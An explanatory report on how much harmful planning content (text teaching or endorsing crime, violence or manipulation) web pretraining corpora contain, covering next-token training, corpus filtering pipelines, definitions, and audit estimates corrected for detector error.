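# Harmful planning content in pretraining data and the minimum rate of dangerous behavior it may set

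## How a language model learns to imitate text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had further training. In the first round of training, called pretraining, developers run the program on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it until its predictions fit that text well. This text is the pretraining corpus. Because the corpus includes so much of what people have written, some of it is harmful planning content, meaning text that sets out, teaches or promotes steps toward violence, crime or manipulation. The effect of this content on a model depends on the training objective and on how much of it developers leave in the corpus.

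### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which becomes the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. A current model has a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens, and at every step it assigns a probability to each of them.

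*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates the step with the phrase "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary reduced to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program writes by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

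Plain sampling produces odd sentences because there are so many unlikely tokens that one of them gets drawn fairly often. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and cuts "that" to 0.02. At 0.1, the probabilities are 0.95 and practically zero. So even with a fixed model, how often a rare continuation appears depends partly on the temperature the operator chooses.

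### Why matching the data gives the lowest loss

During pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in a passage, and the training software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01, and infinite for 0. The software averages these penalties over many tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower the average. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text.

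Suppose the corpus contains the opening "She found a wallet in the street and" 100 times. In 90 cases the text goes on with "returned it" and in 10 with "kept it". Treat each continuation as a single token, and let q be the probability that the model puts on "kept it". The average loss is then

L(q) = −0.1 × ln(q) − 0.9 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability on "kept it" (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.692 |
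| 0.01 | 0.470 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.20 | 0.362 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 |

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. There 0.1/q equals 0.9/(1 − q), so q = 0.1, the frequency in the data. Making "kept it" less likely than it is in the data raises the loss, even if the model would behave better as a result. A model that gives "kept it" almost no probability scores about as badly as one that gives it a probability of one half, and a model that rules it out has an infinite loss.

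The result holds for any number of outcomes. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that the cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero only when they are identical. In the wallet example the constant is 0.325, which no model can reduce because it comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The frequencies also depend on the opening, so the 10% applies only after this one, and an opening about a pickpocket would have its own figure.

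Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match the training distribution exactly. They argue for a weaker property, calibration. In their example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts it rates above some threshold, then multiplying those texts' probabilities by some common factor, and rescaling so that all probabilities still sum to one, would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with roughly the right total.

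That guarantee is modest, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass the same test, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how errors accumulate as a model generates, so a long text can drift from the statistics of the corpus even when each prediction was good. Imitation fairly describes what pretraining aims at and largely achieves over short stretches, but the output does not necessarily reproduce every frequency in the corpus.

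### How developers make a corpus

Most web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, interviewed its staff and found that the archive is a partial and unrepresentative copy of the web. Its crawler favors domains that many other pages link to and is blocked by a growing number of large sites, and English dominates the archive. Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in because some of its users study it, so developers have to do the cleaning. Baack found that the popular filtered versions relied on simple techniques aimed mainly at pornography and at boilerplate such as menu text, and left in much other problematic material.

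The Allen Institute for AI publishes its pipeline in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) starts from 252.6 billion web documents and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Text extraction strips out the code of each web page and keeps the readable text.
2. Simple rules remove addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that are too short, too long or too repetitive, and anything not in English. This leaves 38.8 billion documents.
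3. Deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across pages. This leaves 9.7 billion.
4. Classifiers sort the remainder into 24 topics, one of which is adult content, and 20 levels of quality.
5. Mixing decides how much of each group the model will train on, and how often.

The final mix draws on about 3.15 billion web documents, one in eighty of the original number. Its 5.93 trillion tokens are 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% code, with mathematics and an encyclopedia making up most of the rest. Other corpora add books. The Pile, an older open corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, combines web text with books, Wikipedia and film subtitles, which is one way fiction gets into training data.

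Mixing and deduplication change how often each kind of text appears in the training data, so the web's own frequencies are at best a rough guide to the ones a model learns. To choose a mix, the Olmo 3 team trained many small models on different mixes, scored them on test tasks, and used the results to predict the best proportions. Code makes up about 1.5% of the tokens in the pool of collected text and 6.9% of those in the chosen mix. This is upsampling, adding or repeating a kind of document so that it makes up more of the training data. Deduplication can have the opposite effect, since a manifesto that appears on ten thousand pages may be kept as one document.

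The Olmo 3 quality classifier learned to distinguish examples of helpful answers and conversations from ordinary web text. Its scores also have little to do with harm, so a clear guide to committing fraud could score well.

### Base models and assistants

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since the corpus contains both patterns. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, and Baack judges them very likely to reproduce problematic or biased material from their data. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant.

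Jurafsky and Martin divide this later training into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but the text is a much smaller set that developers assembled. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and a reward-based method makes the preferred kind more likely. In the textbook's example, the question is how to embezzle money. The preferred response is a refusal that mentions embezzling is a felony, and the rejected one opens with advice to create fake expense reports. This training acts on the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, but its capability to write about fake expense reports may well remain.

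The frequency argument above applies only to training that uses cross-entropy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration after pretraining and instruction tuning but gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are consistent with this. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. A claim about how imitation affects a base model therefore needs a separate argument before it applies to the assistant that people use.

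### Precision, recall and false positives

Anyone who filters or audits a corpus relies on a detector, and detectors make mistakes. For example, a detector might flag 170 documents in a corpus of 10,000 that contains 100 harmful ones. If 80 of the flagged documents are harmful, the detector has missed 20 harmful documents and wrongly flagged 90 harmless ones.

- Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful: 80 of 170, or 47%.
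- Recall is the share of harmful documents that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags: 90 of 9,900, or 0.9%.

More than half the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is under 1%, because harmless documents greatly outnumber harmful ones. An auditor who counted flags would report that 1.7% of the corpus is harmful when the true prevalence is 1%. The overestimate is proportionally larger for rarer categories. If only 10 of the 10,000 documents were harmful, the same detector would produce about 8 correct flags and 91 wrong ones, and the count would overstate the prevalence tenfold.

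Much better detectors exist for easier problems. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 89.5% precision, 92.0% recall and a 0.06% false positive rate for a detector that finds scanned pages on which text-recognition software got stuck repeating itself. Harm is harder to detect because, unlike endless repetition, it is not easy to define and does not leave obvious traces in the text.

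### What one developer filters in 2026

Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, has 501 billion parameters that anyone can download. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35% were English web text, 35.5% code, 23.9% science and mathematics, 5% web text in other languages, and the small remainder other material. The web text came from 245 billion raw pages, of which 97 billion remained after Reflection removed exact copies. Reflection processed the non-English pages separately, and the English pages held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced that to 52.7 trillion, rule-based filters to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion.

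Very little of this reduction has to do with safety. Reflection writes in its introduction that it filtered "harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information) before pretraining, but its detailed account lists only three measures: deduplication, to make the model less likely to memorize passages; the removal or redaction of personal data; and the removal of "not safe for work" content, a label that usually means sexual or graphic material. The account does not list instructions for weapons, fraud or coercion as targets. Reflection promises detection "for individual harms" in future models.

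According to the technical appendix, Reflection computed dozens of signals for each web document early in its pipeline, most of them about language, repetition and punctuation. Two concern objectionable content: a count of blocklisted words and a lookup of the site's domain in a public list of website categories. Neither would flag a plan for defrauding pensioners that was calmly written and hosted on an ordinary domain. Reflection's report gives no precision or recall for its safety filters, so people outside the company can't tell how much of the targeted content the filters caught. Reflection relies on post-training to handle harmful requests. In the company's own tests, the post-trained Beam declines or redirects 88.9% of them.

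The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses fine-tuned language models to score every web document for safety, factual accuracy, coherence and several other qualities. A safety score depends on what its developers count as unsafe, and a text that teaches someone to commit a crime can use most of the same words as one that reports the crime.

This raises two questions. How much harmful planning content do developers' training corpora contain? And if a base model tends to match the frequencies in its data, does that content set a minimum rate of dangerous behavior for a system trained by imitation?

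## What counts as harmful planning content

To count harmful planning content, an auditor needs a rule for deciding which documents qualify. No published audit found so far has counted it as a separate category. Auditors have measured related categories, such as offensive language, sexual material or pages they label toxic. How well these serve as proxies depends on how closely their definitions match an exact definition of harmful planning content.

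### The definition

A document is harmful planning content if both of these hold:

1. It describes a course of action aimed at unlawful violence, another crime or manipulation.
2. It gives steps that a reader could use, or it endorses the course of action, which means that the author recommends it or intends to carry it out.

Manipulation here means getting people to act against their own interests by deceiving them or by exploiting fear, dependence or some other weakness.

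The second condition depends on the difference between depicting, instructing and endorsing. A newspaper article about a bank robbery depicts a crime. A manual for robbing banks instructs, whatever its author thinks of robbery. A manifesto that urges readers to join a planned attack endorses it, even if the plan is too vague to follow. The manual and the manifesto count as harmful planning content, but the article counts only if it has enough working detail to serve as a manual.

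Developers already use similar rules for chatbots. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, allows a chatbot to describe a crime but not to "enable, encourage, or endorse" one. The chatbot may also give information too general to act on, but it must not turn available facts into a plan for a crime, even if the user shows no bad intent. *X-Guard* (2025), which describes a multilingual moderation system, similarly permits explanations of how people commit crimes unless the detail could provide a "roadmap" for future ones. Neither document specifies how much detail is too much, so annotators have to judge.

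The closest existing category to harmful planning content is probably NVIDIA's "Criminal Planning/Confessions". According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), it covers statements that encourage or condone specific crimes or could help people plan or execute them. It leaves out manipulation that breaks no law, and it includes confessions, which may contain no plan. NVIDIA's *AEGIS* (2024) explains that the category includes confessions because a perpetrator may tell a chatbot about a crime, a reason that has little to do with web pages.

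Most published categories have this problem because they were written for conversations. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Of the 144 categories clear enough to classify, 104 concern the model's output and 25 concern the user's intent. An auditor who applies a user-intent category to a web page has no user to judge and must infer the author's intent instead.

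### Five neighboring kinds of text

Offensive language is the easiest substitute for harmful planning content to detect, but also the worst. Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring online comments, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or disrespectful enough that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. The tool could therefore give a low score to polite instructions for blackmail and a high score to an argument about football that is full of swearing.

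*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested four filters of the kind developers apply to pretraining data, two word lists and two classifiers, on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately overrepresents sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this is not an error rate for the whole web. The filters also missed many sentences about crime. Among sentences that no filter flagged, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard judged thousands unsafe, and the largest group of these, 24%, concerned nonviolent illegal acts.

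Most sexual content involves no plan to harm anyone. It overlaps with harmful planning where an author sets out a scheme for trafficking, coercion or sexual blackmail, but searching for sexual words can't separate those pages from the rest.

News and scholarship about harm are harder to separate from harmful content, because they can contain the same sentences. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, as a historian does when quoting a threat. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on pairs of texts in which one person made a hateful or false statement and another rebutted it. GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation. Newer models may well do better, but an auditor can't assume they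 can tell use from mention.

Dual-use technical knowledge, such as organic chemistry or network security, doesn't meet the first condition. A chemistry textbook may contain steps that a poisoner could use, but it doesn't describe a course of action aimed at poisoning anyone.

Fiction often describes such a course of action, usually without endorsing it. *AILuminate* makes an exception for narratives, so a chatbot may write a scene where one bank robber encourages another to go through with a heist. An earlier version of the benchmark, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), excludes harms that cannot occur, such as violence against fictional characters. *BingoGuard* (2025) adds four levels of risk to the usual yes-or-no label. It places violent literary scenes that are not extremely graphic at level 2, alongside opinionated views on violence, and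 places threats and fantasies about how to harm someone at level 3.

### Safe, topical and toxic

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, comes closest to applying these distinctions to pretraining data. It sorts web pages into five categories of harm and, within each category, labels a page safe, topical or toxic. Safe pages have nothing to do with the harm, topical pages report or discuss it, and toxic pages promote or enable it. A page can belong to several categories.

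| Category | Topical example | Toxic example |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral documentation of extremist activity | Endorsement of terrorism |
| Ideological harm | Academic study of conspiracy theories | Deliberate health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Clinical sexual health resources | Graphic exploitation material |
| Illegal activities | Tutorials on ethical hacking | Detailed guides to financial fraud |
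| Self-inflicted harm | Addiction recovery programs | Romanticized suicide methods |

A plan for a terrorist attack would count as toxic under hate and violence, and a guide to fraud or smuggling under illegal activities. A plan to kidnap someone for ransom could reasonably go under either.

Mendu and colleagues have no separate category for manipulation. Scams fall under illegal activities, political radicalization under ideological harm, and sexual coercion under sexual content. Advice on controlling a spouse through guilt and isolation has no obvious place, particularly where it breaks no law. One of their examples is a passage that advises the reader to deceive a man with a faked pregnancy test. They label it toxic but don't report its category. An auditor therefore can't calculate a total for manipulation from their figures.

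The toxic label also covers much more than planning, including racist abuse, false health claims and pornography. Sexual pages make up more than half of what Mendu and colleagues labeled toxic in Common Crawl. Even the illegal activities category includes advertisements for drug markets, not only guides to fraud.

Two experts labeled 491 pages with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, so trained people can apply the scheme fairly consistently. The researchers then wrote instructions for GPT-4o to label pages the same way. For toxic pages about hate and violence, its precision was 73% and its recall was 61%. Mendu and colleagues attribute this weak result to pages that only report an incident, which is again the confusion between use and mention. For illegal activities, precision and recall were both 77%, but the test set contained only 21 such toxic pages.

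### Six hard cases

The table applies the definition to six kinds of text that an auditor is likely to find in a corpus.

| Text | Harmful goal | Usable steps | Endorsement | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist novel | The characters' | Rarely | By characters only | Rarely |
| Court record of a fraud | The defendant's | Sometimes | No | Only if the steps are usable |
| Guide to spotting scams | The scammer's | Sometimes | No | Only if the steps are usable |
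| Manual of military strategy | Usually lawful force | Some | Yes | Usually not |
| Sales course in persuasion | Only where it deceives or exploits | Yes | Yes | The manipulative parts |
| Forum post boasting of a crime | The author's | Often none | Yes | Only if it describes how |

A heist novel may contain a long and careful plan, but the novelist has usually invented the building, the alarm and the habits of the guards. If one page describes a real technique accurately enough to copy, an auditor who counts documents adds the whole novel to the total, while one who counts tokens can add only that page.

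Court records state who did what and in what order, because the court has to establish it. Many frauds depend on one company's accounts or one victim's trust, so a reader could not repeat them from the judgment. Other frauds would work again elsewhere, and a detailed record of one counts as harmful planning content even though the judge condemns the fraud. Mendu and colleagues would presumably call both kinds of record "topical".

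Most guides to spotting scams describe the scammer's moves only as warning signs, so they don't count as harmful planning content. A guide that reproduces a complete working scam would count, despite its good purpose. Automated labelers can also mistake harmless text for harmful content. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, found that a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, treated scam-baiting (playing along with scammers to waste their time) as help with crime.

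The word "unlawful", which *AILuminate* also uses in its category for violent crimes, excludes the manual of military strategy. This exclusion is debatable because such a manual teaches people to deceive and kill opponents, and a model can learn from that whether or not the war is legal. Someone measuring all the strategic violence in a corpus should count these books separately.

Whether the sales course counts as harmful depends on how manipulation is defined. A lesson on explaining a product's benefits is ordinary persuasion, while a lesson on inventing a deadline to frighten the customer is manipulation. Much of a real course falls between the two, and published taxonomies offer little help in classifying it. Safe-Child-LLM, one of the benchmarks in Egal and Taskin's audit, has a "Hateful or Manipulative Speech" category but no published definition for it.

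A boast about a crime endorses the act, but it isn't planning content unless it describes how the author committed the crime. NVIDIA's category would still include it as a confession. The boast may also be a joke or a lie, and a short post rarely gives enough context to tell. *AEGIS* has a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases, which developers can treat as safe or unsafe depending on how strict they want the system to be.

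### Why intent and usable content give different totals

An auditor can judge a document by what its author wants or by what a reader could do with it. Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus describe a plan for a crime:

- 10 endorse the plan and give usable steps.
- 20 endorse it but stay vague.
- 15 give usable steps without endorsing it.
- 55 do neither.

Suppose 30 documents count as harmful when labeled by intent and 25 when labeled by usable content, with only 10 documents in both groups. The definition above would include all 45 documents that are in at least one group. The two labels will disagree like this wherever some authors want to cause harm but don't explain how, and others give usable explanations with no harmful intent.

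Mendu and colleagues describe their labels as based on intent, so a tutorial on ethical hacking is labeled topical no matter how usable its steps are. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, labeled documents without regard to the author's aims when it tested filters for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its harmful test documents were a model's answers to dangerous weapons questions, and its harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions.

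Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, avoid the choice by giving each conversation two separate labels, one for an attempt to cause or obtain harm and one for harmful material that appears in it. If a user asks for a defamatory message and the chatbot refuses, the conversation gets only the first label. A conversation in which a user innocently asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread may get only the second.

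Which total is better depends on what the auditor wants to predict. The count of documents with usable steps seems more relevant to a model's capability, and the count of documents that endorse a plan to its propensity. Neither total covers everything a model learns to imitate, since it is also trained on the 55 documents that only depict a plan.

Small changes in wording matter too, especially for crime. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 test conversations under six different definitions of nonviolent crime, and compared the results with one another and with human labels. Any two sets of labels differed on 21% to 59% of the conversations. For hate speech, the range was 0.3% to 2%. The conversations came from a benchmark of harmful requests, so borderline cases were much more common than they would be on the web. Still, "nonviolent crime" ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing,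 and a one-paragraph definition leaves the reader to decide where most of the boundary lies.

With a severity scale, researchers still have to choose the score at which text counts as harmful. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) scores web text from 0 to 5. A brief mention of a crime or a depiction of moderate violence gets a 3, detailed references to illegal activities get a 4, and text that promotes or teaches illegal acts gets a 5. The scale also covers other kinds of harm, so a prejudiced remark can get a 3 and the disclosure of someone's personal information a 5.

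Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran the resulting classifier on part of Dolma 3, the corpus used to pretrain Olmo 3. It gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or more and 1.0% a score of 5. Even the 1.0% figure was far too high, because when Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 975 of the documents with a 5, it confirmed the score for only 2.7% and judged 61% benign. Typical false positives included safety data sheets, spam and source code.

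## What audits of web text have found

Published estimates of the harmful share of pretraining corpora range from 0.01% to more than 16%. The audits covered different corpora and searched for different things, and their detectors often disagree. For harmful planning content, the most useful figures come from Mendu and colleagues, who found that 0.7% to 0.9% of web pages promoted or enabled illegal activities. The true share could be about 1%, or less than half that, depending on how often their labels were wrong.

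### Early audits of hate speech and sexual content

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), an early audit of Common Crawl, sampled a random 1% of the files in the release for November and December 2020, which came to 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages as hate speech. An older kind of classifier, trained on forum posts and tweets, flagged 4.02%, and a search for hateful phrases flagged 6.38%.

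These totals are fairly close, but the methods picked out different pages. The older classifier found conspiracy theories and debates about racial supremacy, while many of the neural network's hits were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The result of the phrase search depends heavily on its threshold. Luccioni and Viviano counted pages with at least three listed phrases. A threshold of one phrase would have raised the share to 17.78%, and a threshold of ten would have lowered it to 1.16%.

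They also checked whether a common quality filter would remove this material. The filter scores each page by how well a language model trained on clean text, such as Wikipedia, can predict it. In the best-scoring third of pages, 0.42% had at least three sexual terms, compared with 1.36% in the whole sample. Hate speech hardly changed, and the neural network flagged a slightly higher share of pages (5.77%).

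*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a cleaned corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl. Dodge and colleagues didn't estimate how much of C4 was harmful, but they published versions with and without its blocklist applied. Comparing the two versions shows that the blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%. This is a poor estimate of harm because a single listed word was enough to remove a page. They also found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

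*Llama 2* (2023) reports a much lower figure. HateBERT, a hate speech classifier, gave about 0.2% of the English documents in Meta's pretraining corpus a score of 0.5 or higher. Meta deliberately left these documents in.

As *Dolma* (2024) explains, Meta scored each line of a document and then averaged the scores. If five lines of a fifty-line page score 1 and the rest score 0, the page gets 0.1 and doesn't count as toxic. The 0.2% therefore covers mostly pages that are hateful throughout, and a long forum thread with a few hateful posts would not be counted. HateBERT also misses a lot of harmful text. When Mendu and colleagues tested a different version of HateBERT on web pages, it found only 29% of the toxic ones, even with a threshold of 0.05.

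DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) scored short passages instead of whole documents with Perspective API, the comment-scoring tool described earlier, and 0.8% of them had a toxicity score above 0.5. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared ten corpora, including collections of scientific papers, computer code and image captions. A classifier found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of the documents, depending on the corpus, while a search based on a taxonomy of toxic terms found it in 0.01% to 16.6%.

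### Three million pages labeled by GPT-4o

Mendu and colleagues report crime and violence separately, which makes their audit more relevant to harmful planning. They had GPT-4o label a million English pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered version of Common Crawl from the company Hugging Face. The audit separates toxic pages, which promote or enable a harm, from topical pages, which report or discuss it. The table shows the percentage of pages with each label.

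| Category | Common Crawl, toxic | C4, toxic | FineWeb, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, topical | FineWeb, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
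| Any category | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

The toxic columns add up to more than their totals because a page can belong to several categories.

Common Crawl has nearly twice the toxic share of C4, and almost all of the difference is sexual content. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxic shares in C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters for hateful and sexual terms. These filters seem to have very little effect on the share of content about illegal activities, which is 0.8% in Common Crawl, 0.7% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb also contain more news, health and legal pages and fewer shopping sites, so their topical shares are two to three times as high as Common Crawl's.

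The shares of pages labeled toxic for illegal activities and for hate and violence are the closest available proxies for the share of harmful planning content. These labels apply to pages that promote or enable a crime or violence, which is close to the definition of harmful planning content. Together they cover at most 1.0% of pages in Common Crawl and C4 and 1.2% in FineWeb.

Both rows include pages that don't belong, such as racist abuse and advertisements for drug markets. Smuggling accounts for 47% of the illegal activities category and hacking for 33%. Everything else, including financial fraud, makes up about a fifth of the category, or less than 0.2% of all pages.

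They also leave out some harmful planning content, including several kinds of manipulation. A page that explains a crime in usable detail without promoting it may get the topical label. If one in ten of FineWeb's topical pages about illegal activities contained usable steps, those pages would add 0.24 percentage points to the 0.9%.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

With a million pages per corpus, random sampling error should move the 0.8% figure by only about 0.02 percentage points. Labeling mistakes are a much bigger source of error. Missed pages lower the estimate, and false alarms raise it.

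If p is the true share of harmful pages, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate, the share of pages it flags in total is

observed share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

true share = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

The observed share of content about illegal activities in Common Crawl is 0.8%, and GPT-4o's recall for this category was 77% in Mendu and colleagues' test. For hate and violence, the observed share is 0.2% and recall was 61%. Mendu and colleagues don't report the false positive rate, so the table shows what the true shares would be under four assumed rates.

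| Assumed false positive rate | True share, illegal activities | True share, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.16% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because false positives alone would exceed the total number of flags from GPT-4o. Raising the false positive rate by half a percentage point cuts the estimate for illegal activities by more than half. For hate and violence, a false positive rate of 0.2% would explain the entire observed share.

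GPT-4o's false positive rate on the 491 pages that experts labeled is too high to apply to the web as a whole. Of these pages, 21 were toxic pages about illegal activities. Precision and recall were both 77%, so GPT-4o must have wrongly flagged about 5 of the other 470, or roughly 1%. At that rate, it would have flagged about 1% of Common Crawl by mistake, but it flagged only 0.8% in total.

The 491 pages are not a random sample. Mendu and colleagues first had GPT-4o search a million pages for anything remotely related to their categories, which left about 50,000. They then chose pages from each sensitive topic and added some unrelated ones. Harmless pages in this set are often news reports about terrorism or articles about drug policy, which are easy to mistake for harmful pages. Most harmless pages on the web don't resemble these, so the false positive rate on ordinary pages must be lower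 than 1%.

If the 77% precision held for the web as a whole, the false positive rate would be about 0.2% and the true share about 0.8%, because the false alarms and the missed pages would cancel out. But precision changes with the mix of pages, so there is no particular reason to expect it to hold.

The recall figure is also uncertain because the test set had only 21 toxic pages. Its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 89%, which would put the true share of illegal activities between 0.7% and 1.1% at a false positive rate of 0.2%. Recall may also be lower on the whole web than in the test, since a harmful page that GPT-4o missed in its first search was unlikely to reach the test set.

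### A second estimate from a recheck

To measure a false positive rate of 0.2% to within 0.1 percentage points, experts would have to read about 8,000 random harmless pages. Rechecking a random sample of the flagged documents takes less work and gives the precision directly. Minder and colleagues did something similar when they rechecked Dolma 3.

As described earlier, their classifier gave 1.0% of documents the highest severity score, 5, but Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed only 2.7% of the ones it checked. Another 3.7% of documents had scored 3 or 4, and Claude raised 0.3% of a sample of these to a 5. Combining the two groups gives

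1.0% × 2.7% + 3.7% × 0.3% ≈ 0.04%

or about one document in 2,600. This is roughly a twentieth of Mendu and colleagues' share for illegal activities alone.

Several things could explain the gap. The highest score on a severity scale is probably harder to reach than the toxic label, Dolma 3 had already been heavily filtered, and the two audits used different models as the final judge. The 0.04% estimate is also likely too low, because Minder and colleagues didn't recheck the 95.3% of documents that scored below 3. If one in a thousand of those should have scored 5, the estimate would more than triple.

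Together, the two audits suggest that between a few hundredths of a percent and about 1% of English web documents promote or teach crime. The share that counts as harmful planning content could fall outside that range, because neither audit used that definition.

### Counting documents and counting tokens

Nearly all of these figures are shares of documents, but a model trains on tokens. Harmful documents make up the same share of tokens as of documents only if they are as long as the others on average.

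The share of documents a filter removes can differ widely from the share of tokens. C4's blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, reducing the dataset from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, according to Dodge and colleagues. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones averaged 427, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

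Document length affects how Mendu and colleagues' results convert into tokens. C4 has 365 million documents, so a toxic share of 0.7% for illegal activities comes to about 2.6 million documents. These contain 1.1 billion tokens if they are of average length, or 3.6 billion (2.3% of the corpus) if they are as long as the documents that the blocklist removed. Dodge and colleagues counted tokens with software that mostly keeps whole words together, so a language model would probably split the same text into somewhat more tokens.

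Document counts are especially misleading when a corpus includes books, because they give a novel the same weight as a forum post. In DeepMind's corpus, the average book had 120,000 tokens and the average web page had fewer than 1,000. *Scaling Language Models* therefore sampled its passages in proportion to tokens. Its estimate that 0.8% of the text is toxic isn't directly comparable with Meta's figure of 0.2% of documents.

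Repetition also changes the share. In the part of Dolma 3 that Minder and colleagues used, 4.7% of documents scored 3 or more, but they contained 5.5% of the tokens (27.6 billion out of 500 billion). Document length may explain some of the difference, but the corpus also repeats higher-quality documents two to seven times, and the 4.7% leaves out most of those repeats.

Neither count measures how much of a document is planning. As with the heist novel, an auditor would have to label passages instead of whole documents to find that out.

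### Searching for phrases

Maini and colleagues propose a safety report card for every pretraining corpus, and they made one for FineWeb. It gives severity scores and shows how often certain phrases occur per million tokens. The phrases for violent crimes include "bomb attack" and "mass shooting", and those for nonviolent crimes include "identity theft" and "money laundering".

Anyone can repeat this method on a whole corpus, but the search terms are mostly words used by reporters, prosecutors and banks. A government website that warns against money laundering will use the term repeatedly, while someone who explains how to do it may never use it. The list for suicide and self-harm even contains "suicide hotline". The counts probably reflect how much text discusses these topics more than how much of it is toxic.

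Lists of swear words also miss most harmful pages. Maini and colleagues tested several detectors against labels from GPT-4o-mini. At a severity threshold of 3, a profanity checker found 9% of the harmful pages, and Llama Guard, a classifier Meta built for chatbot conversations, found 26%. Their own combination of two classifiers found 75%.

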